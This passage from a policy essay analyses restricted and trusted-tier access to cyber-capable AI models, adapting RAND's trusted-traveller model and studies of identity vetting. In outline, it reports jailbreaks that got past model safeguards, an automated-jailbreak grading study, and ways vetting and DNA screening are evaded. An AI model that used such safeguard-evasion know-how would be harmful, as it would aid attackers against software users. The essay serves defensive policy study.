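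A restriction therefore keeps a given level of capability from capable attackers for roughly four to seven months. At the notional $8 million a year for criminal groups, a six-month delay would be worth $4 million. Newer closed models can open the gap again, so a company that continues to restrict its best model keeps attackers about half a year behind.

The true lag may be a little shorter, because the UK institute did not try to maximize the open models' performance. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that privately run agents would help criminals at many stages of an attack, since most criminal operations have no single bottleneck.

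Other closed models can shorten the delay further. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on the UK institute's expert-level tasks within about three weeks. An attacker needs to get past only the more permissive company's screening, so GPT-5.5 helps attackers if OpenAI's screening is less strict than Anthropic's. Some work doesn't need a frontier model. Researchers could already use other means to find many of the bugs that Mythos was finding, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

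Slow vetting shortens the head start that restricted access gives defenders. If attackers would get similar capabilities four months later, a defender who waits two weeks for approval loses about an eighth of that head start.

### Capability and the software around the model

All these tests compare models, but an attacker uses a model with other software. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that offensive capability belongs to the whole system: the model, the harness (the software that directs the model and gives it tools), and the task and test used to measure that capability. On this view, restricting the model is necessary but not sufficient to stop attackers.

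Their main experiment used a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws, and a tiny open-weight model that runs on a laptop. The harness supplied pattern-matching rules, hand-written test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors. The full system found all nine flaws in about four minutes. Without the handmade parts, the model could not trigger any of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two.

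This shows that a model's score can reflect work its tools did, but not that a good harness turns a weak model into a dangerous attacker. Riegler and colleagues had refined the harness over five versions against the same nine flaws, and conventional tools found nearly everything. They did not vary the size of the model, and they do not claim that systems matter more than models. AgentFlow, a separate project they cite, provides better evidence that the harness matters. With the same model, success rates on 89 tasks ranged from 20 to 80% depending on the harness. AgentFlow's automated search for better harnesses, using an open-weight model, also found ten previously unknown flaws in a real browser, although it needed 192 graphics processors for a week.

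In a second experiment, researchers ran 225 automated jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safeguards, against each of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. An AI judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful, but a human reader found no usable harmful content in any of Claude's answers. The human reader counted 45.8% of the attacks on GPT-4o as successful. A company that estimated R from the AI judge's scores would have overstated what attackers could get from Claude. Only one person read the answers. Automated graders that also counted partial help rated a few of Claude's answers harmful but still found a large gap between the models.

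Both R and S should therefore describe what a particular attacker can do with a complete system. This partly supports restricting access, because few novices can build a good harness, and a weak free model is of little use to them without one. Riegler and colleagues accept this but reply that policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who can build a harness, and that anyone can use one once somebody publishes it. They also argue that limiting access is a sensible precaution, because a developer's tests show only what its own staff got out of a model, and outsiders may get more.

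### The suspension of two models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive covering Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Riegler and colleagues describe it as suspending access by foreign nationals. Woodward and Rogoyski specify that Anthropic needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Because the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing it, once its own researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

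The two papers agree on these events but emphasise different causes. Woodward and Rogoyski link the directive to the models' reported ability to find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Riegler and colleagues cite Anthropic's understanding that the trigger was a jailbreak, which was essentially a request for the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, said the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. If this is true, R − S for that jailbreak was close to zero, and the suspension took the models away from defenders while denying attackers almost no capability.

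Afterwards, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time. This rule applies the same subtraction of S from R. If the government and Anthropic had shared such a scale in June, they would have had something concrete to argue about.

### Whether defenders use the delay

Supporters of restriction can accept that attackers will catch up and still argue that a few months are valuable if defenders use them to fix flaws. Fasano and colleagues defend the limited release of Mythos Preview by pointing out that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. Unlike restriction, patching makes an attack less likely to succeed whichever model the attacker uses, and it continues to work after attackers catch up.

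The public record suggests that software flaws are found much faster than they are fixed. Anthropic keeps a ledger of flaws it has found in open-source software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 37,966 findings in the ledger by early November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

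The ratio makes the maintainers look slower than they are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic listed only 2,096 of the 26,153 findings as reported to maintainers, so most of the backlog still had to be checked and reported. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger also omits vulnerabilities that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in the survey of Glasswing partners may have been repaired at a much higher rate, but no published data shows this.

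A later count is more favourable. By 30 November Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629 of them, or 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That was almost eight months after Glasswing began, longer than most estimates of the lag. The article also reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These issues are not equivalent to the open-source vulnerabilities, but an organisation with paid staff and control over its own code can move faster than a volunteer project.

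Attackers can still exploit a flaw after its fix is published. In open-source projects, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3, which compromised all six Firefox releases tested. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on preparation and testing. Similar attacks on Chrome failed. The researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shortening the time between publication and delivery to users.

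Admitting more people who can find flaws will therefore add little lasting protection unless someone also checks the reports, writes the patches and gets them installed. Anthropic has begun offering open-source projects free scans through OSS Scanner, but scans can add to maintainers' work. According to VulnCheck, the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. A company that restricts a model to give defenders more time should offer early access to people who can repair the software, and should pay for some of the repairs.

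## The trusted-traveller model and how far it applies to AI

Default safeguards withhold the same help from attackers and defenders. A trusted tier restores it to defenders, but attackers can apply too. Shortly before PreCheck began, researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, studied this problem for airports. *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011; journal version March 2012) examined when such a programme makes flights safer even though terrorists try to join it. The results were theoretical because no government-run programme existed yet, as ASIS International's *RAND* (2011) pointed out.

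### How the RAND model works

The model compares screening with and without a trusted-traveller programme, keeping total effort the same. Every traveller gets an equal share of that effort without a programme, while under one, screeners shift some of it from travellers who pass vetting to everyone else. Effort can be anything that improves a search, such as staff time or better machines.

The chance of detecting an attacker depends on the effort r that screeners spend on that person:

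**P = 1 − e^(−r)**

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The chance is zero when r is zero and rises towards 100%, with each extra minute of searching adding less than the one before. The formula comes from the mathematical theory of search. Experiments on how long people examine baggage X-rays have produced similar curves.

In the paper's first example, screening detects 60% of attackers, which corresponds to r = 0.92. Half of all travellers then become trusted, and screeners halve the effort they spend on each of them, to r = 0.46. Detection in the trusted lane falls to about 37%. Since the two groups are the same size, the effort saved on each trusted traveller goes to one of the others, which raises r in the public lane to 1.37 and detection there to about 75%.

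The share of attackers caught falls by 23 percentage points in the trusted lane and rises by only 15 in the public lane, because the curve is flatter higher up. The programme therefore helps only if fewer than about 39% of attackers are in the trusted lane. If none are, 25% of attackers get through, compared with 40% without the programme. If half are, 44% get through.

The gain also depends on how many people join. If only a tenth of travellers were trusted, halving their screening would raise detection in the public lane from 60% to 62%.

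### What happens when attackers apply

Jackson and colleagues then modelled what happens when attackers apply for trusted status. They assumed 625 million trips a year, 100 of them by attackers. They counted trips rather than people, so the 100 could be ten attackers travelling ten times each. In the model, vetting rejects most attackers but also some honest applicants. A rejected attacker goes back to the public lane with no other penalty. Screening of trusted travellers can fall by at most 75%, because someone might trick or force an honest member into carrying a weapon.

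Suppose screening detects 80% of attackers at the start, so 20 of the 100 get through without a programme. Half of the public and a quarter of the attackers apply. Vetting rejects 70% of attackers and 20% of honest applicants. The result follows in four steps:

1. Of the 25 attackers who apply, 7.5 become trusted. The other 92.5 stay in the public lane.
2. Of all travellers, 40% become trusted.
3. A 75% cut in their screening frees enough effort to give everyone else 50% more. Detection falls to 33% in the trusted lane and rises to 91% in the public lane.
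4. About 5.0 attackers get through the trusted lane and 8.3 through the public lane, or 13.3 in total.

The programme prevents a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, even though trusted attackers, who make up 7.5% of all attackers, carry out more than a third of the attacks that still succeed.

With better vetting, which rejects 90% of attackers and 10% of honest applicants, only 8.9 get through. About two-thirds of this improvement comes from keeping attackers out. The rest comes from admitting more honest people, which frees more effort for the public lane. (One heading in the paper gives the better check's false positive rate as 20%, but the note below it and the arithmetic both give 10%.)

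The next table shows how many of 100 attackers get through when screeners choose the best possible cut for each case. Without a programme, 20 get through in every case.

| Public applying | Vetting rejects | No attackers apply | 5% apply | 25% apply | 50% apply | All apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 70% of attackers | 18.0 | 18.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| | 90% of attackers | 17.7 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
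| **25%** | 70% of attackers | 14.8 | 15.6 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| | 90% of attackers | 14.1 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| **50%** | 70% of attackers | 8.9 | 9.8 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| | 90% of attackers | 7.5 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 13.3 |

In the cases marked 20.0, the scheme never helps, and the best policy is to screen everyone equally. The formula implies a simple rule for when this happens. Some cut in screening will help only if the share of attackers who hold trusted status is smaller than the share of all trips that trusted travellers make. When a quarter of the public applies and the weaker check wrongly rejects a fifth of them, trusted travellers make 20% of trips. If every attacker applies, 30% of attackers become trusted, and the scheme fails. (In the first 20.0 in the top row, the shares are 7.5% and 8%, so there is a gain, but it is too small to show.)

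A large cut can do harm even where a small one helps. If half the public and all the attackers apply under the weaker check, the best cut is about 16%, which lets 19.6 attackers through. A 75% cut would let about 26 through. Nobody running a real programme knows how many attackers are applying, so Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for conditions in which any cut is better than none. That means attracting many honest members, deterring attackers from applying, or vetting more accurately. They estimate that in extreme cases vetting would have to reject more than 95% of attackers. Good existing screening also makes a programme harder to justify, because the public lane has less room to improve.

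### Limits of the model

The formula assumes that screening effort varies smoothly, but real screening changes in jumps, since a lane either has a body scanner or does not. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this. Brad Ideas' *The efficacy of trusted traveler programs*, a blog post about the paper, argues that the problem cancels the paper's positive results. The formula suits a programme of random intensive searches in which trusted people face a lower chance of a search, but not one that drops a known step. If trusted travellers keep their shoes on, an attacker with trusted status will put the weapon in a shoe, and the chance of finding it may fall from 60% to almost zero, rather than to 37%. PreCheck drops known steps, though it adds some random searches, so the objection applies to much of what the TSA later built.

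The model's inputs are also guesses. Jackson and colleagues found only fragmentary public data on how well checkpoints work, and no agreement on how accurately any background check identifies attackers. A planner can use the model to see which conditions matter, but still has to find out whether they hold.

Another limit is that screening may divert attackers. An attacker who expects a 91% chance of detection may take a job at the airport, which gives access to secure areas after a modest check, or attack something else. Jackson and colleagues think some would still try the checkpoint, since terrorists differ, but they describe their estimates as best cases because others may be diverted. They also warn that if an attacker came through the trusted lane, the political reaction might force officials to abandon a programme that was preventing more attacks than it allowed.

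A later analysis of PreCheck, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck* (2016), found a much smaller effect than the best cases in the RAND tables. Under most realistic assumptions, PreCheck increased risk reduction, perhaps by up to 1%, while under the worst assumptions it decreased risk reduction by about 0.1%. But the benefits of shorter queues were "very substantial". These results are also modelled, but they suggest that even at airports the main benefit may go to honest travellers.

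### A stricter default as the counterpart of extra screening

For an AI company, the nearest equivalent to moving screeners from one lane to another is to make the default safeguards stricter for unvetted users and relax them for vetted ones. The strict default is more tolerable if the defenders it hinders most can get vetted access.

Anthropic did something like this in June 2026, when it released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers have a "safety margin", meaning they block some requests that are probably harmless to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting that it would block many more harmless requests. After Amazon researchers found a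 way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained another classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more routine coding and debugging. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles blocked requests, so legitimate users often get a weaker answer instead of none.

The strictness depends on the type of request. Anthropic divides security work into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware, which offers far more to attackers than to defenders
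- **High-risk dual use**, such as exploit development and penetration testing
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find
- **Benign use**, such as debugging and installing patches.

The company said it expected to block the high-risk dual-use category until it had "better controls to limit access to known good actors". A trusted tier provides those controls. The safety margin mainly affects low-risk dual-use work, where the company expected to allow many requests but still block a large fraction.

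OpenAI also links the two policies. It announced stronger baseline safeguards and its first trusted tier together in February 2026. Its *Cyber Safety* describes trusted access as a way for developers to keep advanced capabilities while the company adjusts its classifiers for everyone else.

A company can impose a strict default before it opens a broad trusted tier. Fable 5 had its large safety margin from June, but most security teams could not apply for Mythos until October. Anthropic said it set the margin so that it could offer the model's other capabilities widely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the same reason for Fable's current safeguards. General release is thus at least as important a motive for a strict default as having a trusted tier.

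### A worked example for AI access

The following numbers are invented. An AI company's default safeguards block 90% of attackers, and monitoring stops half of the rest before they get useful help. So 5% of attackers succeed.

The company then opens a trusted tier. This tier blocks only 30% of attacks, and monitoring again stops half of the rest, so 35% succeed. Vetting admits 10% of the attackers who apply, and those it rejects keep using the default service.

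If the company leaves the default as it was, every attacker it admits pushes the average success rate above 5%. The tier can improve security only if the default becomes stricter. Suppose default blocking rises to 94%. An unvetted attacker's chance of success falls from 5% to 3%. If s is the share of attackers who apply:

**Average success rate = 3% + s × 10% × (35% − 3%) = 3% + 3.2% × s**

If a quarter of attackers apply, 3.8% of all attackers succeed, rising to 6.2% if they all apply. The scheme keeps the success rate below the old 5% only if fewer than 62.5% of attackers apply.

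That threshold is sensitive to the other assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one number and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | The scheme beats the old 5% if |
|---|---|
| None | fewer than 62.5% of attackers apply |
| Default blocking rises only to 92% | fewer than 32% apply |
| Vetting admits 20% of attackers who apply | fewer than 31% apply |
| Vetting admits 5% of attackers who apply | any number apply (4.6% succeed at worst) |
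| Trusted users face no blocking at all | fewer than 43% apply |
| Monitoring in the tier stops 80% of the attackers whom blocking misses | any number apply (4.1% succeed at worst) |

The row without blocking is the AI version of the shoe problem. Anthropic publishes which kinds of work each tier unlocks, so an attacker who wants an exploit knows which tier to apply for. Safeguards that block an average of 30% across all requests could still block almost none of the requests for that exploit. Such estimates should therefore use the blocking rate for the most harmful task the tier allows. OpenAI still blocks malicious requests from vetted defenders, so a tier's safety also depends on how well a classifier can distinguish permitted work from similar malicious work.

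### Similarities and differences between airports and AI access

| Feature | Airports | AI access | Does the RAND model carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lighter checks after vetting** | Attackers can apply for the trusted lane | Attackers can apply for the trusted tier | Yes |
| **Residual checks** | Metal detector, some random searches | Remaining blocks, monitoring | Yes |
| **Accuracy of vetting** | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, with the same weakness |
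| **Diversion** | To other routes or targets | To other models and tools | Yes |
| **Attackers who fail vetting** | Return to the public lane, but may risk arrest | Keep default access and can usually reapply | Yes, and more exactly |
| **Screening effort** | Limited, so one lane's gain is another's loss | Mostly automatic, so the company can screen everyone more strictly | No |
| **Honest members** | Each frees effort for the public lane | Have no direct effect on the default | No |
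| **Length of use** | One trip at a time | Many requests over months | Partly |
| **Harm** | Soon after the check, on the flight | Elsewhere and later, often out of the company's sight | No |
| **Records for vetting** | Government watchlists, criminal and intelligence records | Documents, public registries, account history | No |
| **Main benefit** | Detecting more attackers in the public lane | Work that defenders do with the access | No |

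An AI company has no fixed screening budget, which changes the argument for a trusted tier. An airport does, so it screens trusted travellers less in order to screen the public lane better. In the worked example, the company could raise default blocking from 90% to 94% without admitting anyone to a trusted tier, and 3% of attackers would succeed. Compared with that policy, a trusted tier always raises the share of attackers who succeed, by up to 3.2 percentage points. The main limit on a stricter default is the burden it puts on honest users, so the tier has to be justified by the good those users do when they have access.

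A better classifier can block fewer honest users without a trusted tier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports a wide safety margin because of the model's greater cyber skills, but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. One reason is that Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code but still blocks the search in compiled programs, where attackers often have to work because they lack the source. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic considers the safeguards as strong as before, and by its account no users faced stricter checks in exchange.

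Human effort is still scarce, however. Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards before the launch of Fable 5, and its reviews of Red Team applications are running late. RAND's assumption that total effort is fixed is realistic for reviewers, who can use the time they save on easy applications for difficult ones. The automatic checks described in the system card save effort in a similar way. A quick check of the model's internal activity covers all traffic and passes anything related to security to a second model, which examines it more closely. This allocates effort according to the request, as profiling does, and needs no trusted users.

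Membership numbers also matter less for AI. In the RAND model, a programme needs many honest members because each one frees some screening effort. Jackson and colleagues estimated that the 500,000 to 800,000 most frequent flyers could account for 10% of trips, but that reaching 50% would take 10 to 17 million members. The AI formula above does not include the share of honest users in the trusted tier. A company can therefore keep its tier small without weakening the default, and OpenAI says it wants very few users to need to join.

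A small tier raises a question of fairness. Brad Ideas suggests that trusted traveller programmes exist largely to placate frequent flyers and influential people, which allows the authorities to search everyone else more harshly than the public would otherwise accept. The same could happen with AI if large security firms get access and stop complaining about the default restrictions, which would then fall mainly on students and hobbyists, who have less influence. Complaints from approved users would then be a poor measure of whether the default is too strict.

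### Repeated use and repeated applications

An AI user can try many times. If an unvetted attacker had an independent 5% chance on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 40%. For a trusted attacker with a 35% chance on each attempt, it would be almost 99%. How repeated attempts affect the scheme depends on the kind of harm. If an attacker needs only one working exploit, the trusted attacker's chance of success levels off near 100%, while the stricter default still lowers everyone else's chance from 40% to 26%. Even if all attackers applied for trusted status, about a third would succeed at least once, compared with 40% before. If each success does fresh damage, the total number of successes matters, and the 62.5% threshold still holds.

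Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again, and a company that notices an attack can close the account. The company can also compare months of requests with the work an applicant described, whereas an airport screener sees a passenger for only a few minutes. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme, except some exempt organisations, so that it can monitor misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

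Attackers can also apply more than once. Jackson and colleagues knew it was unrealistic to assume that terrorists could be rejected without penalty, since they would risk discovery and arrest. They found that arresting some applicants would improve security slightly and discouraging others from applying would improve it much more. A company cannot arrest anyone, and Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after a week. If each application had an independent 10% chance, seven attempts would give an attacker a 52% chance of admission, and the scheme in the worked example would beat the old 5% only if fewer than 12% of attackers applied. The attempts are probably not independent, since a reviewer who rejects a forged certificate once is likely to reject it again, but an applicant also learns from each refusal. An evaluation of the scheme therefore needs to estimate an attacker's chance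 of admission across all attempts.

### Delayed harm and missing records

Airport screeners who find a weapon prevent the harm, because the passenger has not yet boarded. An AI model gives its help during the conversation, and the attacker uses it later on somebody else's computer. Closing the account does not take back a working exploit that the user has already copied. In the worked example, monitoring stops half of the attackers whom blocking misses, but this is only true if it stops them before they have the help they need. A review that finds the misuse a week later can prevent the next attack and help an investigation, but an attacker found that late should not be counted in that half.

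The delay also makes vetting mistakes harder to detect. An attack on an aircraft is public, and investigators can trace how the attacker passed security. A company whose model was used in an intrusion may never hear of it, or may be unable to connect it with a user. A low count of known incidents in a trusted tier is therefore weak evidence that vetting works.

Private companies also have less information about applicants than the government does. The US government has the TSA's watchlists and the border agency's risk assessments of international passengers, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI companies have no equivalent list of malicious hackers, and in June 2026 Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign. The 10% admission rate in the worked example would be ambitious for a company that relies on documents and public registries, at least against an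 attacker with a real identity and no record.

### Defenders' work as the main benefit

Jackson and colleagues measured success by the number of attackers who got through and did not count travellers' convenience. Faster screening does not help passengers stop a hijacking, but giving honest users access to a better AI model can prevent attacks, because security teams can use it to fix flaws that attackers would have used. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) presented helping defenders as the purpose of wider access and announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

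In the worked example, 3% of attackers succeed under the strict default alone, and 3.8% succeed with the tier if a quarter of attackers apply. If the company's model were the only tool attackers had, defenders would need to reduce the damage from successful attacks by 21% to offset that increase and justify the tier. But patches also protect against attackers who use other models or none. If those attackers did nine times as much damage as the ones using the company's model under the strict default, a reduction of less than 3% across all attacks would be enough. The company therefore has reason to favour defenders whose fixes protect many people, and to check that approved users do fix things.

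A company can also give people some of the benefit of a stronger model without granting them trusted status. Claude Security, a product that scans an organisation's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for people to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Customers get the model's results without direct access to it. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes research into this approach, which it calls "cyber-tool provision" and which would limit a general-purpose model to specific defensive functions. An attacker could still use the product to scan someone else's code, and it cannot replace open-ended work such as penetration testing. But it lets a company help many more defenders with routine scanning and patching without having to judge whether each one should have direct access to the model.

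## Checking identity, organisation and purpose

The worked example assumed that vetting admits one in ten of the attackers who apply. Whether a real company can match that rate depends on what its checks prove. An applicant for a trusted tier makes three separate claims: that they are who they say they are, that they are competent, and that they mean no harm. Reviewers can easily confuse these claims because every genuine document makes an applicant look more trustworthy, even though a valid passport or diploma doesn't show that the applicant means no harm.

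Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. Most customers want it for research or medicine, but someone could use certain "sequences of concern" to build a dangerous pathogen. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance from 2024. Under all four, firms should verify every customer's identity. When a customer orders a sequence of concern, firms should also verify legitimacy, which mostly means that the customer belongs to a genuine research institution, and legitimate use, which means that the customer has a good reason to want that sequence. A scientist with a real post and an approved project can pass both checks and still misuse the material.

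### Identity documents and selfies

A government photo document and a matching live selfie are good evidence that the applicant is the document's owner, but they do not show whether the applicant has relevant skills or good intentions, or who will use the account later. In 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that use its models through their own software. Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner pointed out in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* that this check verified organisations rather than individual users, and that criminals can hijack a verified account.

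Once a company knows an applicant's name, it can check it against government watchlists. This is the only part of the identity check that bears on intent, but it is less effective than it sounds. According to Carter and colleagues, most countries have no sanctions list of their own, and few publish one that is well organised and easy to find. Shared names and names in non-Latin scripts also make it harder to match an applicant to a listed person. Sanctions lists cover only people a government has already identified and chosen to name.

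The check is easy for someone with a passport from a country the company supports. It is harder for people without one, and for security researchers who work under a pseudonym and do not want a company to hold their real name. Weaker identity checks can also burden people unfairly. DNA firms often check that a customer's email address belongs to the institution the customer names, but legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses even when they work at well-established universities.

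### Business registration

A registration number shows that a legal entity exists, but not what it does or who controls it. According to Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, anyone can set up a shell company, which has no real business, online within hours or days for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. The person named on the company's papers may be a stand-in for the real owner.

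Britain and the European Union have promoted public registers of companies' real owners. Owners must declare themselves by law, but they do not have to provide proof. The British register has included an owner named Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A reviewer who finds an applicant's company in a public register may therefore be relying on unverified information that the applicant supplied.

After verifying a person and a company, a reviewer must still verify the link between them. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) describes this as a central difficulty for banks, which must establish both a customer's identity and that the customer really owns the company. An AI company needs to know that the applicant has authority to act for the organisation. Anthropic accepts an organisation's application only from an owner or administrator of its account. This proves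 that the applicant controls the account, but not that they have authority within the company it is named after. Calling the company on a number the reviewer has found independently would provide better evidence.

Registration is easy for established companies but awkward for informal groups. Many open-source projects, for example, have maintainers but no legal entity, so their members may have to apply as individuals and accept the lowest tier.

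### Field experiments on company agents and banks

Banking-style identity checks have a long record, and researchers have tested them by experiment. International rules require the agents who set up companies to identify the real owners. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent agents emails from fictitious consultants who wanted a company and asked what documents they would need. They randomly varied the consultant's nationality and the wording, so that some customers looked riskier than others. Findley and colleagues compare the two rounds:

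| | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents in the pool** | 3,773 | Over 6,000, some kept for a separate study |
| **Approaches** | 7,146 | About 5,400 |
| **No reply** | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| **Refused the business** | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| **Asked for certified identification** | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| **Asked for identification, but not certified** | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| **Asked for no identification** | 8.7% | 10.0% |

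(The published percentages do not add up to exactly 100.)

Among agents who replied in the first round, 22% asked for no identification. The figure is 48% if uncertified copies also count as a failure, according to EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. A customer who wanted an untraceable company had to approach an average of 11 agents in the first round and 10 in the second. The two pools of agents differed, so the decline may not be real, but ten years of new rules on company ownership had produced no visible improvement.

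The rich OECD countries that wrote the rules did worse than offshore financial centres at checking identity. A customer had to approach about 10 agents in those countries to be offered a company without being asked for identification, compared with more than 25 in offshore centres. Of the 660 replies from American agents, 274 made such an offer.

Agents also failed to take more care with riskier customers. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that fewer agents replied when the email suggested a risk of corruption, but compliance fell as well. Offering to pay a premium also reduced compliance, and mentioning international law had no significant effect.

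The researchers then tested banks, which face closer regulation and much larger fines. This time they registered real companies and sent about 5,000 banks 15,563 emails asking to open an account. Some companies came from Australia or New Zealand, which the researchers treated as low-risk. Others came from places that banks are supposed to associate with corruption, secrecy or terrorist financing. The companies' stated turnover ranged from $500,000 to $30 million. Banks answered 22.7% of the emails.

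Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, conclude that banks barely distinguished, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk customers. The size of the turnover made no difference either, which counts against the idea that banks knowingly accept risk for profit. In the 2021 draft, the strongest warning signs, a link to Pakistan or an outright demand for secrecy, led more banks to refuse but did not lead banks to ask for more proof. The researchers' explanation is that large organisations replace judgement with routine, so staff follow the same script for everyone. The 116 scholars asked beforehand to predict the results had expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk.

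Not all of these findings apply to AI companies. Applicants to Anthropic's programme go through a single portal that requests documents from everyone, so an attacker cannot keep emailing different clerks until one forgets to ask for them. Many of the agents and banks that failed to reply may also have been screening out suspicious strangers, although the researchers think most never answer such emails. On the other hand, the experiments recorded only which documents firms said they would require and did not test whether staff would have noticed a forged passport.

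The finding about routine is the more worrying for AI access, because a reviewer with a long queue and a two-day target can easily tick off the passport, the registration number and the certificate without asking whether they are consistent with each other. A company that wants a risk-based process should write down in advance which features of an application trigger which further checks, rather than rely on reviewers' suspicion.

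### Professional evidence

Certifications, accreditations and credited vulnerabilities are the best evidence of competence an applicant can offer. However, a skilled criminal could pass the same practical hacking exam as a legitimate tester. Checking competence still has some security value because it excludes novices, but it does much less against organised criminals and states.

Credit for a reported vulnerability is also some evidence of good conduct, because the finder told the maintainers about the flaw instead of selling or using it. But an attacker can report a minor flaw and keep a serious one secret, and AI models have made minor flaws much easier to find. A long history of careful reports is therefore better evidence than a single recent credit, which is all that Anthropic requires of a testing firm.

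Some of the accepted evidence is hard to check. Smaller testing firms can submit a redacted contract or test report, but the redaction may remove the name of the client who could confirm it. Anthropic also accepts the applicant's own website for some items, such as a description of the applicant's services.

Checking public records is slow. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) tested two experienced people and five AI models on the profiles of 41 real researchers, each paired with an invented order for a sequence of concern. The screeners had to confirm the researcher's institution and email domain, search sanctions lists and look for relevant past work. The people were right about whether to raise a concern 89.0% of the time and the best AI system 90.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A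 human check cost about $14 per customer, compared with $1.18 for the best AI system, including a person's review of its report.

These accuracy figures apply to customers who were not trying to deceive anyone. In a small additional test, the researchers used a fabricated customer from a company whose web address matched a real Belgian company's except for the ending. Eight of ten AI set-ups attributed the real company's record to the impostor, although all ten caught most of the other warning signs. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a human reviewer could easily make the same mistake, because every fact in the public record was true but described a different company.

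Screening can also fail because nobody acts on missing evidence. For *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) ordered DNA fragments related to ricin and the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. They used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology, and the delivery address was the office of a nonprofit with no laboratory. Thirty-six suppliers shipped the fragments, and only one of them asked for evidence that someone had authorised the work.

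Some of the 35 firms may have shipped the sequences without checking the customer, rather than checking and being fooled. The test could not establish how many had failed to recognise the sequences and so had no reason to look more closely. Some firms told Edison and colleagues that they had recognised the sequences but shipped them because the individual fragments were legal and harmless. Several said that they would lose customers to less careful rivals if they demanded authorisation. AI companies face the same commercial pressure, since a tester who has to wait two weeks for approval can try another company's model.

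Acelas and colleagues warn that professional checks mean slower reviews and more suspicion for customers with little public record, including junior staff, startups and researchers in poorer countries. Students and self-taught hackers would probably face the same problems. References are one remedy. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, US government guidance in 2010 let DNA firms use them to vet customers who had no institution or publications. An AI company could also accept a reference from an approved organisation, provided that the referee had something to lose by vouching for the wrong person.

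### Stated purpose

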